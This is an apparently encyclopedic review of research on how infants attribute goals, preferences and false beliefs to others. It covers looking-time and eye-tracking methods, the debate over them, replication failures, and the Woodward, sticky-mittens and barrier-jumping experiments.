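# How infants understand other people's goals and false beliefs

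## Goals, beliefs and how infants are tested

Infant social cognition is the branch of developmental psychology that studies how babies make sense of other people. Since the 1990s, researchers have asked whether children in their first two years see others as having goals, preferences and beliefs, or see only movements and places. The capacity to attribute such mental states to others and use them to predict action is called a theory of mind. The term comes from a 1978 paper on chimpanzees by David Premack and Guy Woodruff.

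Infants can't say what they think another person wants, so researchers have to infer it from their behavior. For much of the twentieth century, that behavior was taken as evidence that infants understood little. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that infants under eight or nine months usually fail to search for an object they have just watched someone hide, and he concluded that they could not represent a hidden object. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes how researchers in the 1980s began measuring how long infants look, which requires no skill with the hands. Those studies used objects such as boxes and screens, and others later used the same method to study how infants understand people.

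### What an observer might represent

Suppose a woman has twice opened the left of two boxes and taken out a toy. An infant watching her could be representing a movement and nothing more: the arm goes left. Or the infant could take the action as aimed at the toy, which is goal attribution, and might go on to credit her with a preference, a standing disposition to choose this toy over another. Then there is the matter of what she has information about. She knows where the toy is if she saw it go in, and she is ignorant if she has no information about its place. A belief is different again, because it has a content that can fail to match the world. If someone moved the toy to the right-hand box while she was out, she now has a false belief, and she will act on it with confidence. (Psychologists use "agent" for anything an observer treats as acting for a goal, so the woman could equally be an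 animal, a robot or a triangle crossing a screen.)

Once the toy has moved to the right, observers of these four kinds should expect different things of her next reach:

| What the observer represents | She saw the toy move | She missed the move |
|---|---|---|
| Her movement only | Left | Left |
| Her goal | Right | Right |
| Her goal, and whether she knows | Right | No particular expectation |
| Her goal and her belief | Right | Left |

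Moving the toy separates a person's movement from her goal, because reaching for the same toy then takes a different movement. To separate her goal from her knowledge, researchers need to compare a woman who saw the toy move with one who didn't. Bloom and German (2000), following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, explain that true beliefs are of little use for showing that an observer understands belief. Anyone who knows that the chocolate is in the basket can expect a person looking for food to try the basket, without considering what that person believes.

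Tracking ignorance and tracking false belief lead to different predictions in only one cell of the table. According to Powell, Hobbs and colleagues in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, an observer who tracks only ignorance should make no prediction and look about equally long at either reach, while one who tracks the false belief should find a reach to the toy's real location surprising. That cell is still ambiguous on its own. The movement-only observer also expects "left", so the experiment needs a condition where the woman saw the move. An observer who assumes that uninformed people get things wrong expects "left" too.

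### The verbal false-belief task

In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned Dennett's point into a story for children. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Children are then asked where Maxi will look for it. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) write in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* that four- and five-year-olds often answer "the cupboard", whereas three-year-olds typically name the drawer. No three-year-old passed in the original experiment, according to Zimmer (2025) in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*.

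The better-known version, from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), uses two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. Two control questions, about where the marble really is and where it was at the start, check that the child followed and remembered the story. In a second trial, the marble ends up in the experimenter's pocket. Of 27 typically developing children, with a mean age of four years and five months, 23 answered the question about Sally correctly in both trials. So did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children, whose difficulties were the subject of the study. Every child answered the control questions correctly.

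Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 false-belief studies and found that children moved from below-chance to above-chance answers over the preschool years, in every country and on every variant of the task they examined. Three-year-olds score below chance because they systematically answer from reality, whereas children who were merely confused would guess and score around chance. Wellman and colleagues took this pattern as a sign of real conceptual change, because a young child can think of desire as an urge towards something in the world, but understanding belief requires the idea that a person has a picture of the world that may be wrong.

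Success at fifteen months would therefore be startling, and Powell and colleagues describe the first report of it as "a scientific sensation". One explanation for the gap is that answering a direct question uses up most of a toddler's mental resources. A 1994 experiment by Wendy Clements and Perner, cited by Zimmer, had provided an earlier hint of this. Children between three and four and a half looked towards the place where an agent falsely believed an object to be, though more than half of them named the wrong place when asked.

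### Four ways of testing infants

The violation-of-expectation method grew out of habituation, in which an experimenter repeats one event until the infant's looking declines. Each trial ends when the infant looks away, typically for two seconds. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) apply a standard rule that an infant has habituated once total looking time over the last three trials is no more than half that over the first three. About half the studies they collected use a fixed number of trials instead. The experimenter then shows two test events, one that fits the expectation under study and one that breaks it, in an order that varies across infants. The result is positive if infants look longer at the event that breaks the expectation. In a 1985 experiment that Margoni and colleagues treat as the method's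 starting point, infants of five and a half months watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. The experimenters then placed a box in its path. Infants looked longer when the screen made its full swing, apparently through the box, than when it stopped at the box after 120 degrees.

Infants may also look longer for other reasons. They tend to keep looking at what is familiar until they have fully taken it in, and then turn to what is new. In one study, infants of three and a half months preferred a familiar object after 10 seconds of exposure and a new one after 30. One event may also be more eye-catching than another. Experimenters add control conditions to check for these causes. When nine-month-olds looked longer at a person who gave two items to one puppet and none to another, the uneven display itself might have held their attention, so the researchers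 repeated the events with puppets that neither moved nor talked, and the difference disappeared. A null result is harder to interpret, because infants may lack the expectation or the film may have run too fast for them.

Anticipatory looking tests measure where a child expects an actor to reach before the outcome is shown. The child first watches films in which an actor retrieves an object, and learns the cues that come before a reach. In the test film, the action stops before the outcome, and an eye-tracker records where the child looks. The prediction counts as correct if the child looks where the actor should reach, given her goal or belief. But children may just look where the hand went last time, and Zimmer cites replications in which one- to three-year-olds did so rather than look to the goal. Many children also make no prediction. An influential 2007 study analysed only children who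 had looked to the correct side on the last practice trial, which is reasonable, but its result therefore describes a selected group.

In a choice task, the infant watches two characters behave differently. For example, one helps a third character up a hill and the other pushes it down. An experimenter then offers the infant both characters and notes which one it reaches for. The result is positive if more infants choose the same character than chance would plausibly produce. Colour, shape and side can all affect the choice, so experimenters vary them across infants. Features tied to the role itself, such as a pleasing movement that appears only in the helper's scene, are more of a problem. A reach also shows what the infant likes, but not what it expects others to do. Margoni and colleagues point out that infants may help a stranger themselves and yet look equally long whether a character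 helps, ignores or hinders a stranger.

Helping tasks are the closest of these tests to ordinary life. In Powell and colleagues' version, with children of 17 to 20 months, one experimenter put a toy tiger in one of two boxes and left the room. A second experimenter moved it to the other box with a "sneaky" expression and locked both. The first came back, tugged at the now empty box and looked puzzled. Of 94 children, 59 went to the box with the tiger in it, more than chance would predict, as though they understood that she wanted the toy and was trying the wrong box. But they might just have wanted the tiger themselves. Researchers can test this by adding a condition in which the first experimenter watches the move and tugs at the empty box anyway, presumably because she wants it open for some other reason. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this condition. They also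 note that she may seem less interested in the toy if she watches it being moved without protest, which would change the children's guess about her goal regardless of what they understood about her beliefs.

Results like this one can be given a rich or a lean interpretation. On a rich interpretation, infants have concepts of mental states, and the child thinks the woman believes the tiger is still in the first box. Lean interpretations explain the same behaviour without such concepts, by association, novelty or a rule about how people act. Other interpretations fall in between. For example, a child who understood only that the woman did not know where the tiger was could have helped in the same way.

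### The dispute over looking time

Most of the evidence from the first year of life rests on looking time, and psychologists disagree about how strong that evidence is. In *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, Paulus (2022) argues that it no longer should. He ranks looking methods by how much a researcher has to assume. Showing two pictures side by side requires few assumptions, because the researcher concludes only that the infant can tell them apart. Habituation adds assumptions about memory. Violation of expectation requires the most, because the researcher has to infer surprise from long looking and then knowledge from surprise. Paulus thinks both inferences are weak. People also stare out of fear or desire, and they can understand something without being surprised.

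Paulus also raises empirical objections. A computer model containing only activation and inhibition reproduced the drawbridge results. When other researchers showed adults three films from infant false-belief studies, the adults found only one plausible. Paulus adds that nobody who spends time with babies sees them reasoning about beliefs. Defenders reply that other tasks are too demanding for infants to show what they know, but Paulus asks what failure could then count against the method.

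Stahl and Kibbe (2022) replied directly in defence of the method. Margoni and colleagues, including Renée Baillargeon, who helped to invent it, give the fullest defence. They accept that a looking difference proves nothing without controls, and that the method gives only yes-or-no answers, so twice the difference does not mean twice the surprise. But they dispute that critics can go on finding lean explanations without end. In their example, infants looked longer when a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen and failed to show up in a high window. Critics suggested that the infants watched only the strip of screen level with the rabbit's face, and so noticed the window with the tall rabbit and never with the short one. For that to be true, infants would have to overlook a window about seven times the size of the rabbit's face on every short-rabbit trial. To explain the mismatch with everyday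 behaviour, Margoni and colleagues point to hidden objects. Young infants can fetch a toy they can see, and their looking times indicate that they remember one they can't see, so the difficulty is probably in doing both at once. This is a fair but limited answer to Paulus, because researchers could check the fetching separately, but the evidence for remembering still comes from looking time.

Researchers can partly test whether infants look longer at unexpected events only because those events are visually new. In each of 76 studies, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months in total, Kunin and colleagues compared two effects: extra looking at an unexpected event and extra looking at an event that was only visually new. The effects were similar in size, at 0.29 and 0.24 standard deviations respectively, but they varied with different factors. Infants who habituated faster responded more strongly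 to visual novelty but no more strongly to unexpected events, while the response to unexpected events was smaller in studies of older infants. If visual novelty explained all long looking, the two effects should have varied together.

Signs of publication bias were mixed. One correction reduced the expectation effect to 0.17, still clearly above zero. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that looking times are noise. It gives much weaker support to the second of Paulus's two steps, because an infant can have expectations about where hands go without having any about minds. The pooled studies also cover infants only up to twelve months old, which leaves out the best-known looking-time tests of false belief.

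### Why laboratories began to pool their tests

Those 76 studies had 25 infants each on average. If 0.29 is the true size of a difference measured within each infant, then by a standard calculation a study needs roughly 95 infants for an 80% chance of detecting it. Small samples are also a problem in choice tasks. In a group of 16, at least 13 infants must reach for the same character for the usual test to distinguish the result from chance, so a single infant's choice can change the conclusion.

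Researchers exclude infants who are fussy, drowsy or distracted, and someone has to judge how fussy is too fussy. In the helping study, Powell and colleagues included 94 children and excluded another 34, 30 of them because they never came to help. Such exclusions are not improper, but a laboratory that sets the rules after seeing the data can unintentionally bias the study towards the result it hoped for. In *Publication standards in infancy research*, Rubio-Fernández (2019) reviewed 15 looking-time studies of false belief and found no sign in the distribution of their p-values that researchers had adjusted their analyses to get significant results. She did find that the field had no agreed settings for running such a study.

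By then replications of the belief experiments were failing. Zimmer lists several and cites a review by Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy in which failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes once unpublished work was included. Each failure was open to dispute, because the original result might have been luck or the new laboratory might have changed a detail that matters to a baby. A multi-lab replication reduces this ambiguity by having many laboratories run one experiment with the same materials. They preregister it, meaning they fix the sample size, exclusions and analysis in writing before testing anyone. One such project, ManyBabies 2, studied what toddlers expect of an agent who does or does not know where something is. It tested 521 toddlers and 703 adults, and its co-authors include both Rakoczy and Baillargeon.

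## Whether infants see the goal of a reach

Most later work on goal attribution builds on an experiment that the psychologist Amanda Woodward published in 1998. An infant sits in front of a small curtained stage with two toys on it, such as a teddy bear on the left and a ball on the right. An actor reaches in and grasps the bear, and repeats this until the infant habituates. Then the experimenter swaps the toys. On some test trials, the actor reaches to the right for the first time and grasps the bear again. On the others, she reaches to the left as before, but grasps the ball.

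Before the bear and the ball swap places, every reach is both to the left and for the bear. After the swap, an infant who had registered only the movement should look longer at a reach to the right for the bear. An infant who had registered the goal should look longer at a reach to the left for the ball, even though the arm moves exactly as before.

Woodward's nine-month-olds and six-month-olds looked longer when the actor took the new toy, and five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern. Other laboratories have repeated this result many times. In *Will any doll do?*, Spaepen and Spelke (2007) tested 16 twelve-month-olds with a doll and a truck, and found a difference in looking time that chance would produce in fewer than one in 10,000 such experiments. The infants generally preferred looking at the doll, so those who had watched the actor reach for the doll had to overcome that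 preference to look longer when she took the truck.

### A goal, or a link between hand and toy

An infant could produce this pattern without any idea of goals. After the infant has seen a hand on a bear many times, a hand on a ball may simply be a new combination. Or the earlier reaches may have drawn the infant's eyes to the bear, so that the ball is still unfamiliar when the hand reaches for it.

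Woodward tested this by replacing the arm with an inanimate object of about the same size. Nine-month-olds who watched it touch one toy did not look longer when it then touched the other. She also found no such effect in six-month-olds, using an object with digits that moved to grasp the toy. A further study checked that the hand had not produced the original result by hiding part of the toy. In 1999 she had an actor touch the toy with the back of her hand. *Infants' Goal Prediction for Simple Action Events* (Elsner and Adam, 2021) reports that infants who saw this formed no expectation about which toy she would touch next. Seeing a person touch a toy repeatedly is therefore not enough for infants to expect her to touch it again. Spaepen and Spelke tested whether the bear was drawing infants' eyes by showing them the two toys in their new places with no actor present. The infants did not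 look longer at the toy the actor had been reaching for.

Guajardo and Woodward, however, found in *Is Agency Skin Deep?* that neither seven- nor twelve-month-olds treated a grasp as goal-directed when a glove covered the hand. Infants did so only after seeing that the gloved hand belonged to a person. If infants recognised goals from the way a hand moves, the glove should have made little difference. A bare grasping hand is also the most familiar of these displays, and infants may take in a familiar event more fully and so notice more when part of it changes.

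Other results are harder to explain by familiarity or by a link between hand and toy. In one experiment, described in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, 13-month-olds habituated to one actor playing with a toy. They looked longer when the same actor switched to another toy, but when a second actor took over, they looked equally long whichever toy she played with. If the infants had simply linked the hand with the toy, that link should have carried over to the second actor. *Infants' Grasp of Others' Intentions* (Woodward, 2009) adds that infants between 9 and 12 months treat an action on a box as aimed at the toy inside it, although the hand touches only the box. And when seven-month-olds have watched an adult reach for one of two toys, they tend to choose that toy themselves, but they choose at random if the adult made only an ambiguous movement towards it.

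Woodward thinks infants see a goal as something that belongs to a person and is separate from any particular movement. She considers it hard to determine, in children who can't talk, whether they also think of a goal as a state of the person's mind.

### A goal, or a preference

Researchers often say that infants in Woodward's experiment learn that the actor prefers the bear. This is a stronger claim than saying that infants attribute a goal to her reach, because a preference should also affect the actor's later choices.

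Some evidence that infants reason about preferences comes from studies summarised in *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*. One group of infants watched an agent approach a target with another object nearby, and a second group watched it approach the same target with no other object present. Both groups then saw test events with two objects. Only the first group looked longer when the agent went to the other object. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* notes that infants typically don't look longer, either, when a hand that has grasped a single object then reaches for a different one. Infants who reason about preferences ought to respond this way, because an agent with only one thing in reach has not shown that it likes that thing better than anything else.

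This also counts against the association account, as *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* points out. The agent and the target appeared together equally often in both conditions, so any learned link should have been equally strong. A lean reading is still possible, though, because the second object in the one-object condition is new at test and may interest infants so much that they look long at everything.

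However, infants can attribute a goal to an agent that has not shown a preference between objects. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, Hernik and Southgate showed infants an agent that repeatedly went around a wall to reach the only object in view. A control group saw the agent take the same path with no wall there. When a second object appeared at test, the infants who had seen the wall still expected the agent to go to the first object. The agent's efficient detour was apparently enough for them to treat that object as its goal.

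The original display has another ambiguity, which Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) set out to remove in *Infants' representations of others' goals*. An actor who always takes the bear and leaves the ball might want the bear, but she might also be avoiding the ball. Either motive would make a reach for the ball surprising. It would make sense for infants to notice avoidance, since a single encounter with a predator can be fatal. Twelve-month-olds do play less with an unfamiliar toy if their caregiver looks disgusted by it.

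Feiman and colleagues kept one object on the stage throughout and replaced the object beside it on every trial. In the approach condition, a hand always picked up the fixed object and shook it. In the avoidance condition, it always picked up the new object instead. Infants then saw the hand either follow its pattern or break it. There were 16 seven-month-olds in each condition. In the approach condition, 14 of the 16 looked longer at the violation than at the expected reach, by about six seconds on average. In the avoidance condition, only 4 did, and the group looked about three and a half seconds longer at the expected reach. A group of 14-month-olds also showed no surprise when the hand took the object it had been avoiding.

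In both conditions, the seven-month-olds looked longer when the hand was holding something new, which could by itself explain these numbers. A third experiment makes this explanation less likely. Feiman and colleagues removed the hand and let the objects move by themselves, and seven-month-olds looked longer when the fixed object, which had always stood still, moved. So they could notice that an old object had broken its pattern, and they did not always look longer when the moving object was new. The most natural conclusion is that infants in Woodward's task learn something about the toy the actor takes and little or nothing about the one she leaves. If they represent her preference, they seem to represent it as an attraction to one object rather than a ranking of the two.

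### This toy, or any toy of its kind

Saying that an actor wants "the bear" leaves open whether another bear would do. In Spaepen and Spelke's example, a man reaching for a toothbrush at his own sink wants that particular one, but in a shop he would accept any toothbrush of the same type. They expected infants at first to see a reach as aimed at a particular object, because young infants track objects mainly by their continuous path through space.

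Twelve-month-olds watched an actor reach for, say, a black female doll next to an orange dump truck. The experimenters then secretly replaced both toys with a white male doll and a red tow truck. The 16 infants looked longer when the actor reached for the new truck than when she reached for the new doll, as though the new doll were an acceptable substitute. Infants who thought she wanted the original doll would have had no reason to expect either reach. When the choice was between two dolls or two trucks, infants looked equally long at both reaches, although another experiment confirmed that they could tell the toys apart. Giving them information that let them follow an individual toy through space made no difference.

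Infants may therefore represent the goal as "a doll", but they could also be using rough features such as eyes and wheels. Spaepen and Spelke do not claim to distinguish between these explanations. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* reports a similar limit on how far infants extend a preference. Thirteen-month-olds extended a person's preference to other objects of the same kind, but not to other people.

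### Where the understanding comes from

Infants usually start to reach for and grasp objects between four and six months, about when they begin to succeed in Woodward's task. Woodward and others have proposed that the two are connected, because an infant has to represent a toy as her goal to guide her hand to it, and she may use this knowledge to make sense of other people's reaches. Individual infants' ability to perform an action also correlates with their ability to understand it in others. Among nine-month-olds, for example, only those who can point understand another person's pointing as being about an object.

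In 2005, Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham tested whether experience causes understanding by training three-month-olds who had no such experience. They put Velcro-covered mittens on the infants and let them swipe for 200 seconds at toys that stuck to the mittens. Infants who had this training before the habituation task looked longer when an actor reached for the new toy, while infants who went straight to the task looked equally long at both reaches. In later studies, some infants instead watched an adult repeat the movements another infant had made. Watching did not have the same effect as the training, which suggests that infants learn more from acting themselves.

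The method has since drawn much criticism. In *The sticky mittens paradigm*, van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020) reviewed the 17 studies that followed the original mittens work. They found weak support for the claim that the training improves reaching. In one influential comparison, the mittens group was already reaching and grasping more before any training (12% of the time, against 5% for the comparison group). They found stronger and more consistent evidence that the training affects how infants see other people's actions. They note that this is a paradox, because that effect was supposed to depend on the improvement in reaching.

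*A Pre-registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022) then tested 96 three-month-olds in Sweden, a third of whom trained with mittens at home for two weeks. After the training, the mittens group made 124 reaches in total, the group whose parents moved the toys for them made 114, and the group with no training made 133. The researchers left the infants' understanding of others' actions to a later report. The study therefore casts doubt on whether the mittens teach infants to reach, but it does not directly contradict Sommerville's result, which required only a few minutes of swiping.

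Infants who have had no training pose a more serious challenge. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, tested 152 three-month-olds and found that they could expect a person to reach efficiently for a ball if her touch made the ball light up. Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, pooled the data on infants who cannot yet reach and report that they succeed after mittens training but also, under some conditions, without it. Perhaps the mittens work by showing infants that a hand changes the object it touches, since the toy comes away with the mitten.

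Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, offer a different explanation of why three-month-olds fail Woodward's task. Before the swap, the actor's reaches fit the goal of getting the bear and the goal of touching the left side equally well. A rational observer would combine this evidence with what she already believed about reaching, which one can write as a form of Bayes' rule:

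odds of an object goal after watching = odds before watching × (probability of these reaches if the goal is the object ÷ probability of these reaches if the goal is the place)

In Woodward's display the ratio in brackets is one, so watching it doesn't change an infant's expectations. A six-month-old who already expects people to reach for objects will continue to expect it. A three-month-old with no such expectation still has even odds, so she should look equally long at both tests even if she understands that the actor has a goal.

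Woo and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 117 infants. They first showed 20 three-month-olds the ambiguous display, with toys that turned blue when the actor touched one of them. The infants looked about as long at a reach for the new object (22.00 seconds) as at a reach to the new place (22.02 seconds). In the next experiment, the actor reached for the same object in two different places, so her goal could not have been to reach one particular place. Infants expected her to reach for that object in a third place. Other infants saw her reach to the same place regardless of which object was there, and they expected her to reach there again. When the actor's movements were passive, infants formed neither expectation.

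The passive movements are important because an infant who was only tracking which things occurred together could have learned from them as well. The experiments come from a single research group, and the infants who succeeded watched over video calls, while those who saw the ambiguous display came to the laboratory. But if the results hold, infants don't need to reach before they can see a reach as having a goal. Their own reaching could still teach them which goals are likely. That would preserve a good part of Woodward's proposal, but the proposal would no longer explain where the idea of a goal comes from. Woo and colleagues also doubt that reaching could give infants this idea, since an infant who felt only sensations and movements would first have to discover that she had goals.

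### Predicting a reach before it ends

All of these looking-time results come from what infants do after the hand has arrived. Erin Cannon and Woodward tested in 2012 whether infants use the goal to predict where a hand will go. Eleven-month-olds watched a hand grasp the same one of two objects three times. The objects then changed places, and in the test film the hand set out but stopped before it had turned towards either. Eye-tracking showed that infants looked ahead to the object the hand had grasped before, even though it was now in a new place. They did not do this when they watched a mechanical claw instead of a hand.

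Other experiments had different results. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* (Daum and colleagues, 2012) used an animated fish that disappeared behind a screen on its way to one of two objects. Nine- and twelve-month-olds looked to where the fish had come out before, three-year-olds and adults looked to the goal, and two-year-olds looked to both places.

Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, looked for what made the difference in five experiments with 144 twelve-month-olds. They began with the fish and changed one thing at a time until they had a close copy of Cannon and Woodward's film, reshot because the original was unavailable. With the fish and the screen, infants made 51 anticipatory looks to the old location and 28 to the old goal. Without the screen, they made 47 and 37, which is no better than guessing. Replacing the fish with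 a human hand should have helped if infants understand people best, but they made 65 looks to the old location and 45 to the old goal. Infants did not anticipate the goal in the close copy either, or in a second study with 104 participants from 11 months to adulthood.

The title calls this a multi-lab replication, but two laboratories each ran their own study, which is a weaker design than many laboratories running the same one. It is still much larger than the original experiments. FORRT's *Infants generate goal-based action predictions*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, lists it as the only recorded replication of Cannon and Woodward, and as a failure. Work with slightly different films has also been inconclusive. In one study, 21-month-olds looked to the goal on the first test trial but were at chance on the second, and in another, two-year-olds favoured neither place.

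Elsner and Adam think prediction is the harder task because the infant has only a fraction of a second to work out the goal and has to look away from a moving hand, which is the most interesting thing on the screen. They also doubt that infants only extend the path of the hand. In one set of experiments, a hand moved towards a large and a small object. Six-, eight- and ten-month-olds looked ahead to the large one when the fingers were open for a wide grasp, but they did not look ahead when the hand was a closed fist. If they had only been extending the path, they should have looked ahead for the fist too. But the shape of the hand showed which object was the target, so the infants did not need to remember what the person had wanted before. The evidence that infants in their first year can use that memory to predict a reach is poor. They can evidently tell, once a reach is over, that the person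 has taken something different, but it is less clear that they expected anything in particular while her hand was still moving.

### Contrary goals in one person

Most of this research is about one goal at a time. Mascaro and Kovács (2026), in *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction*, asked whether infants also assume that a person's goals are consistent with each other. Nine-month-olds saw two hands on a table, one in a white glove and one in a black glove. A screen hid whoever the hands belonged to. The experimenters first raised the screen several times to show that the hands could belong to either one person or two.

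The white hand then collected three toy blocks and lined them up. As it reached for a fourth, the black hand seized its wrist and held it back while the white hand's fingers stretched towards the block. The screen rose to reveal one person or two. In a baseline condition, the researchers edited the fourth block out of the film, so infants saw the same movements but the white hand had nothing to reach for.

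Infants normally look longer at two people than at one, because there is more to see. Mascaro and Kovács predicted that this difference would shrink or reverse after a conflict, since infants who had inferred two people would find one person surprising. The conditions differed as predicted, which suggests that the infants thought a person unlikely to get in the way of her own goal. Infants usually see one person's hand grab another's, but that alone can't explain the result, because the grab was in both films. However, each condition had only 16 infants, and the difference between conditions was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044).

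The same paper extends the idea from action to communication. Fifteen-month-olds watched people point to show where a toy was. When two people pointed to different places, the infants followed neither more than the other. When one person pointed first to one place and then to another, they followed the second gesture. Mascaro and Kovács take this to mean that infants saw the second gesture as a correction, because they assumed that one person would not assert both things at once. A simpler rule, such as going by each person's latest gesture, would produce the same results.

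## Whether infants expect agents to take the efficient path

An infant who expects a hand to take the bear again has linked a person's reach to its outcome, but she may not see the reach as a means of getting the bear. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, suggests testing for this by asking whether we would still expect the action if it weren't needed. People uncork a wine bottle to get at the wine, so it would be odd to see someone uncork an empty one. If infants think about actions this way, they should expect an agent to stop doing something once it no longer helps.

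### The circle that jumped over a barrier

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues tested this with an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a rectangle and came to rest against a large circle. Once the 12-month-olds had habituated, the experimenters removed the rectangle and showed two new events. In one, the small circle jumped as before, although nothing was in its way. In the other, it went straight to the large circle.

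The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already been watching that movement and the straight path was new. Nine-month-olds later did the same, and the difference was significant at both ages (p < 0.05 or better). Six-month-olds showed no such effect.

Infants might also look longer at a jump because it is familiar, or because it is livelier than a slide. To check this, a control group watched the small circle make the same jump with the rectangle behind the circle, blocking nothing. These infants then saw the same two test events and looked about equally long at both. If infants simply preferred the familiar movement, both groups would have looked longer at the jump, since both had seen it many times. The groups differed only in whether the jump had been necessary when they first saw it.

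Whether an action is necessary also affects whether infants interpret a hand's action on a box as aimed at getting the toy inside. Csibra describes an experiment in which some 12-month-olds saw a hand open a box and then grasp a toy standing in front of it, so opening the box was unnecessary. After the toys changed places, these infants formed no expectation about which box the hand would touch, unlike infants who had seen the toy inside the box.

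Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accepted that the infants had attributed a goal to the circle, but not that they had judged it to be rational. In their view, infants simply expect anything with a goal to adjust its movements when conditions change. For example, an infant who had seen a rat swim through a flooded maze would not be surprised to see it run through once the water was gone. The Premacks also objected that if only rational things can have goals, nobody could ever see an agent as irrational. They asked how infants would interpret a ball that cleared the barrier but jumped higher than it had to, or turned flips on the way.

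Gergely and Csibra (1997) replied that they had themselves concluded that infants attribute goals. The original experiment can't settle the rest of the dispute, because both sides predict that infants will expect the straight path. A ball that jumps higher than it needs to is a better test, and other researchers later ran a similar experiment.

### Goal, action and constraints

The 1995 title uses Dennett's term "intentional stance", which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Csibra and Gergely (1998) proposed in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* that infants take a less demanding "teleological stance". An infant taking this stance relates an action to a goal, which is a future state of the world, and to the physical constraints on what the agent can do. The goal explains the action if and only if the action is the most justifiable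 way to reach it within those constraints, which in the barrier task means taking the shortest available path.

*Beyond Rational Imitation* explains that an observer who knows any two of these elements can infer the third. In the barrier experiment, infants knew the goal and could see that the way was clear, so they could infer the action. Csibra describes another animation in which infants had to infer the goal. A large ball followed a small one, which slipped through a narrow gap between two barriers while the large ball went around them. The film ended before the large ball caught up. The experimenters then showed what happened next, after the small ball had stopped. The 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball rolled past the small one than if it stopped beside it. The infants had never seen the large ball catch anything, so they had apparently worked out its goal from the chase.

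Infants can also infer a constraint they can't see. *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events* (Wagner and Carey, 2005) summarises an earlier experiment in which infants watched an agent jump for no visible reason as it went behind a screen. The infants inferred that the screen hid a barrier.

Csibra and Gergely use an old joke to explain why infants need not attribute mental states to expect efficient action. One answer to "Why did the chicken cross the road?" is "to get to the other side", which mentions only the outcome. Another is that the chicken wanted to be on the other side, which means that a representation of that outcome was in its mind before it set off and was a cause of its crossing. The first kind of answer is enough for an infant watching the circles. She can see where the large circle is and whether anything is in the way, and she need not suppose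 that the small circle represents either fact.

Csibra and Gergely admitted that their data can't rule out that infants attribute desires. Teleological explanations could also be a shorthand for mental ones. To tell the two views apart, they suggested testing autistic children, who often fail the Sally and Anne task. If the teleological stance is shorthand for a theory of mind, these children should have trouble with the barrier task too. Csibra and Gergely expected them to pass, but nobody had run the test yet.

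The stance fails when someone pretends or acts on a false belief. Maxi walks to the cupboard although his chocolate is now in the drawer. An observer who considers only where the chocolate really is can't make sense of his walk, because it is a poor way of getting the chocolate. An observer who can attribute beliefs can still assume that Maxi is efficient, given where he thinks the chocolate is. Csibra and Gergely compare this to how mathematicians introduced imaginary numbers so that every real number would have a square root. Success in the barrier task is therefore evidence about how infants understand goals, but it doesn't show whether they understand beliefs.

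### Small jumps and large ones

Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, point out that an infant could pass the barrier task with no general idea of effort. She might have a rule that agents go straight when nothing is in the way. She might have learned during the experiment that this circle jumps just high enough to clear the barrier. Or she might expect an agent that has been efficient to stay efficient, and make no predictions about one that has jumped with no barrier in its way. This last possibility would also explain why the control group looked equally long at both events.

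Liu and Spelke therefore compared two curved paths. Twenty infants aged six months watched a red ball with a face jump over barriers of different heights to reach a blue cone, clearing each barrier by the same margin. Then a very low barrier fell in its way. The ball either made a low jump over it or repeated the high leap it had used for the tallest barrier. Because neither path was straight, a rule about straight lines would not favor either one. The infants looked longer at the high leap (16.2 seconds, against 11.4 for the low jump), although it was the one they had seen before.

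Another 20 infants saw the same movements with all the barriers beyond the cone, and looked about equally long at both jumps (11.2 and 12.8 seconds). So infants don't seem to prefer high or fast jumps in general. But the direct comparison between the two groups was fragile. Its p-value was 0.042, and rose to 0.081 when Liu and Spelke left out one infant with an unusually strong influence on the result.

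In their third and most informative experiment, twenty infants first watched the ball jump over nothing, and then saw a barrier block its way for the first time. They had no evidence that this ball was efficient and no chance to learn how its jumps related to barriers. They still looked longer at the high leap (12.5 seconds versus 10.2). Infants apparently expect efficiency in a new situation even when the agent has been wasteful before. The Premacks' "motor competence" could cover this result only if it were stretched to mean much the same as efficiency. It is less clear how infants judge efficiency. They might compare only the lengths of the paths, without considering effort.

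### Reaches over a barrier at three months

In their 2019 experiments with infants too young to reach, Liu and colleagues used the same logic with a real arm. A gloved hand reached over a barrier to a ball, and then the barrier disappeared. When the hand had picked up the ball, three-month-olds looked about equally long at a direct reach and at the earlier curved one. When its touch had made the ball light up, they looked longer at the curved reach (15.4 seconds, versus 12.4 for the direct one). Infants who had seen the same reaches with the barrier behind the ball looked slightly longer at the direct reach.

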